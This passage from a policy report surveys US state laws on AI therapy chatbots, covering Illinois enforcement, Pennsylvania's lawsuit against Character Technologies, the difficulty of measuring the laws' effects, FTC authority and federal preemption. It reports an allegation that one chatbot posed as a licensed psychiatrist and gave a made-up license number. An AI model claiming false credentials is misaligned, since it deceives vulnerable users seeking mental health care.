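| Tennessee | Not addressed | No | Not addressed |
| Utah | Yes, with disclosures and privacy protections | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| SB 903 (vetoed) | Unclear, because of the review requirement | No, if it is a companion chatbot | Yes, with approval or FDA clearance |

### Enforcement and effects so far

Illinois enforces its law in response to complaints, the Daily Herald reported. The newspaper noted that a company might try to comply by adding a disclaimer to its website, while the state might penalize any chatbot that calls itself a therapist. Mario Treto Jr., who heads the department that enforces the law, would not discuss examples and said he would look at "the letter of the law." The text supports the stricter reading because the ban has no exception for disclaimers. But a company that says its product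 is not therapy has a stronger claim to the self-help exemption.

Relying on complaints is a weakness because users who like an illegal chatbot have no reason to report it, and users it has harmed may not know the law exists. Therapists and competitors are more likely to complain, but they can spot an advertisement more easily than a dangerous conversation.

In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, under an older law, the state's Medical Practice Act. According to Manatt Health, one of the company's chatbots allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave a made-up Pennsylvania license number. The state argues that the company itself practiced medicine without a license, and is seeking a court order without having to prove that a patient was hurt. No court had ruled on the claim when Manatt Health described the case that summer.

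California's hospital and medical associations argued that licensing laws already prohibit psychotherapy by AI, and Pennsylvania is testing a very similar theory in court. If Pennsylvania wins, other states will have less need for a specific ban on AI therapy. If the court decides that a company does not practice medicine through a chatbot's words, a law worded like Illinois's will look much more necessary.

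Woebot should not be counted among the products that these laws drove out. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites a report on its closure dated July 2, 2025, one day after Nevada's law took effect and a month before Illinois's did.

It is still unclear whether the laws have made patients safer. The same committee's July 2026 analysis of SB 903 cites no results from Illinois or Nevada, although both states' laws had been in force for about a year. Most of the 2026 laws are less than six months old.

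Measuring the effects will be difficult even with more time. Researchers could compare Illinois with a neighboring state before and after August 2025, but people in both states can still use ChatGPT, so any difference in outcomes such as emergency visits would probably be small. Researchers would also need to find out what former users of therapy chatbots did next, because a ban could help those who switch to human therapists but may leave those who switch to general-purpose chatbots worse off. Counting the products that disappeared would not show which switch people made.

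### The Federal Trade Commission and federal preemption

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive marketing in any state, including false claims about AI therapy. Its 2025 inquiry into companion chatbots did not create any rules, and Manatt Health found no new FTC activity in its review of health AI policy for the second quarter of 2026. FTC enforcement could not fully replace a law like Illinois's, which prohibits AI therapy even when companies describe it honestly.

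The federal government could also weaken the state laws through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that the administration considers too burdensome. The order also directed the Commerce Department to evaluate such laws by March 11, 2026, but Commerce had not published its evaluation by the summer. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the administration needs a court or Congress to do it.

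In April 2026, in its first case under this policy, the Justice Department joined a suit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. A federal court halted enforcement within days, and in May Colorado replaced the law with a much narrower one. The suit may not have been the only reason for the change, because the governor had already set up a group in October 2025 to revise the law.

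xAI's First Amendment argument against the law could also be used against limits on advertising AI therapy. Courts generally let states ban misleading commercial claims, so a rule against chatbots posing as licensed clinicians would probably survive a challenge. SB 903 would have banned even truthful advertising for a chatbot that works, which would be harder to defend.

Congress has not passed a law that overrides state AI rules. A bipartisan draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years, but it expressly exempts state laws on how people use AI. Most AI therapy laws would probably survive it because they regulate marketing and what therapists do. Nevada's ban on systems "specifically programmed" for therapy comes closest to regulating development, but it prohibits offering these systems, not building them. Senator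 Marsha Blackburn has also released a draft that would preempt state AI laws.

In its *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap Up* (2026), the law firm Epstein Becker Green considers federal preemption unlikely in the near term. If Congress passed a broad override, states would probably argue that these laws regulate the practice of therapy, which states have long controlled through licensing. That argument would be stronger for Vermont's rule, which covers mental health services with or without AI, than for Utah's, which applies only to chatbots.
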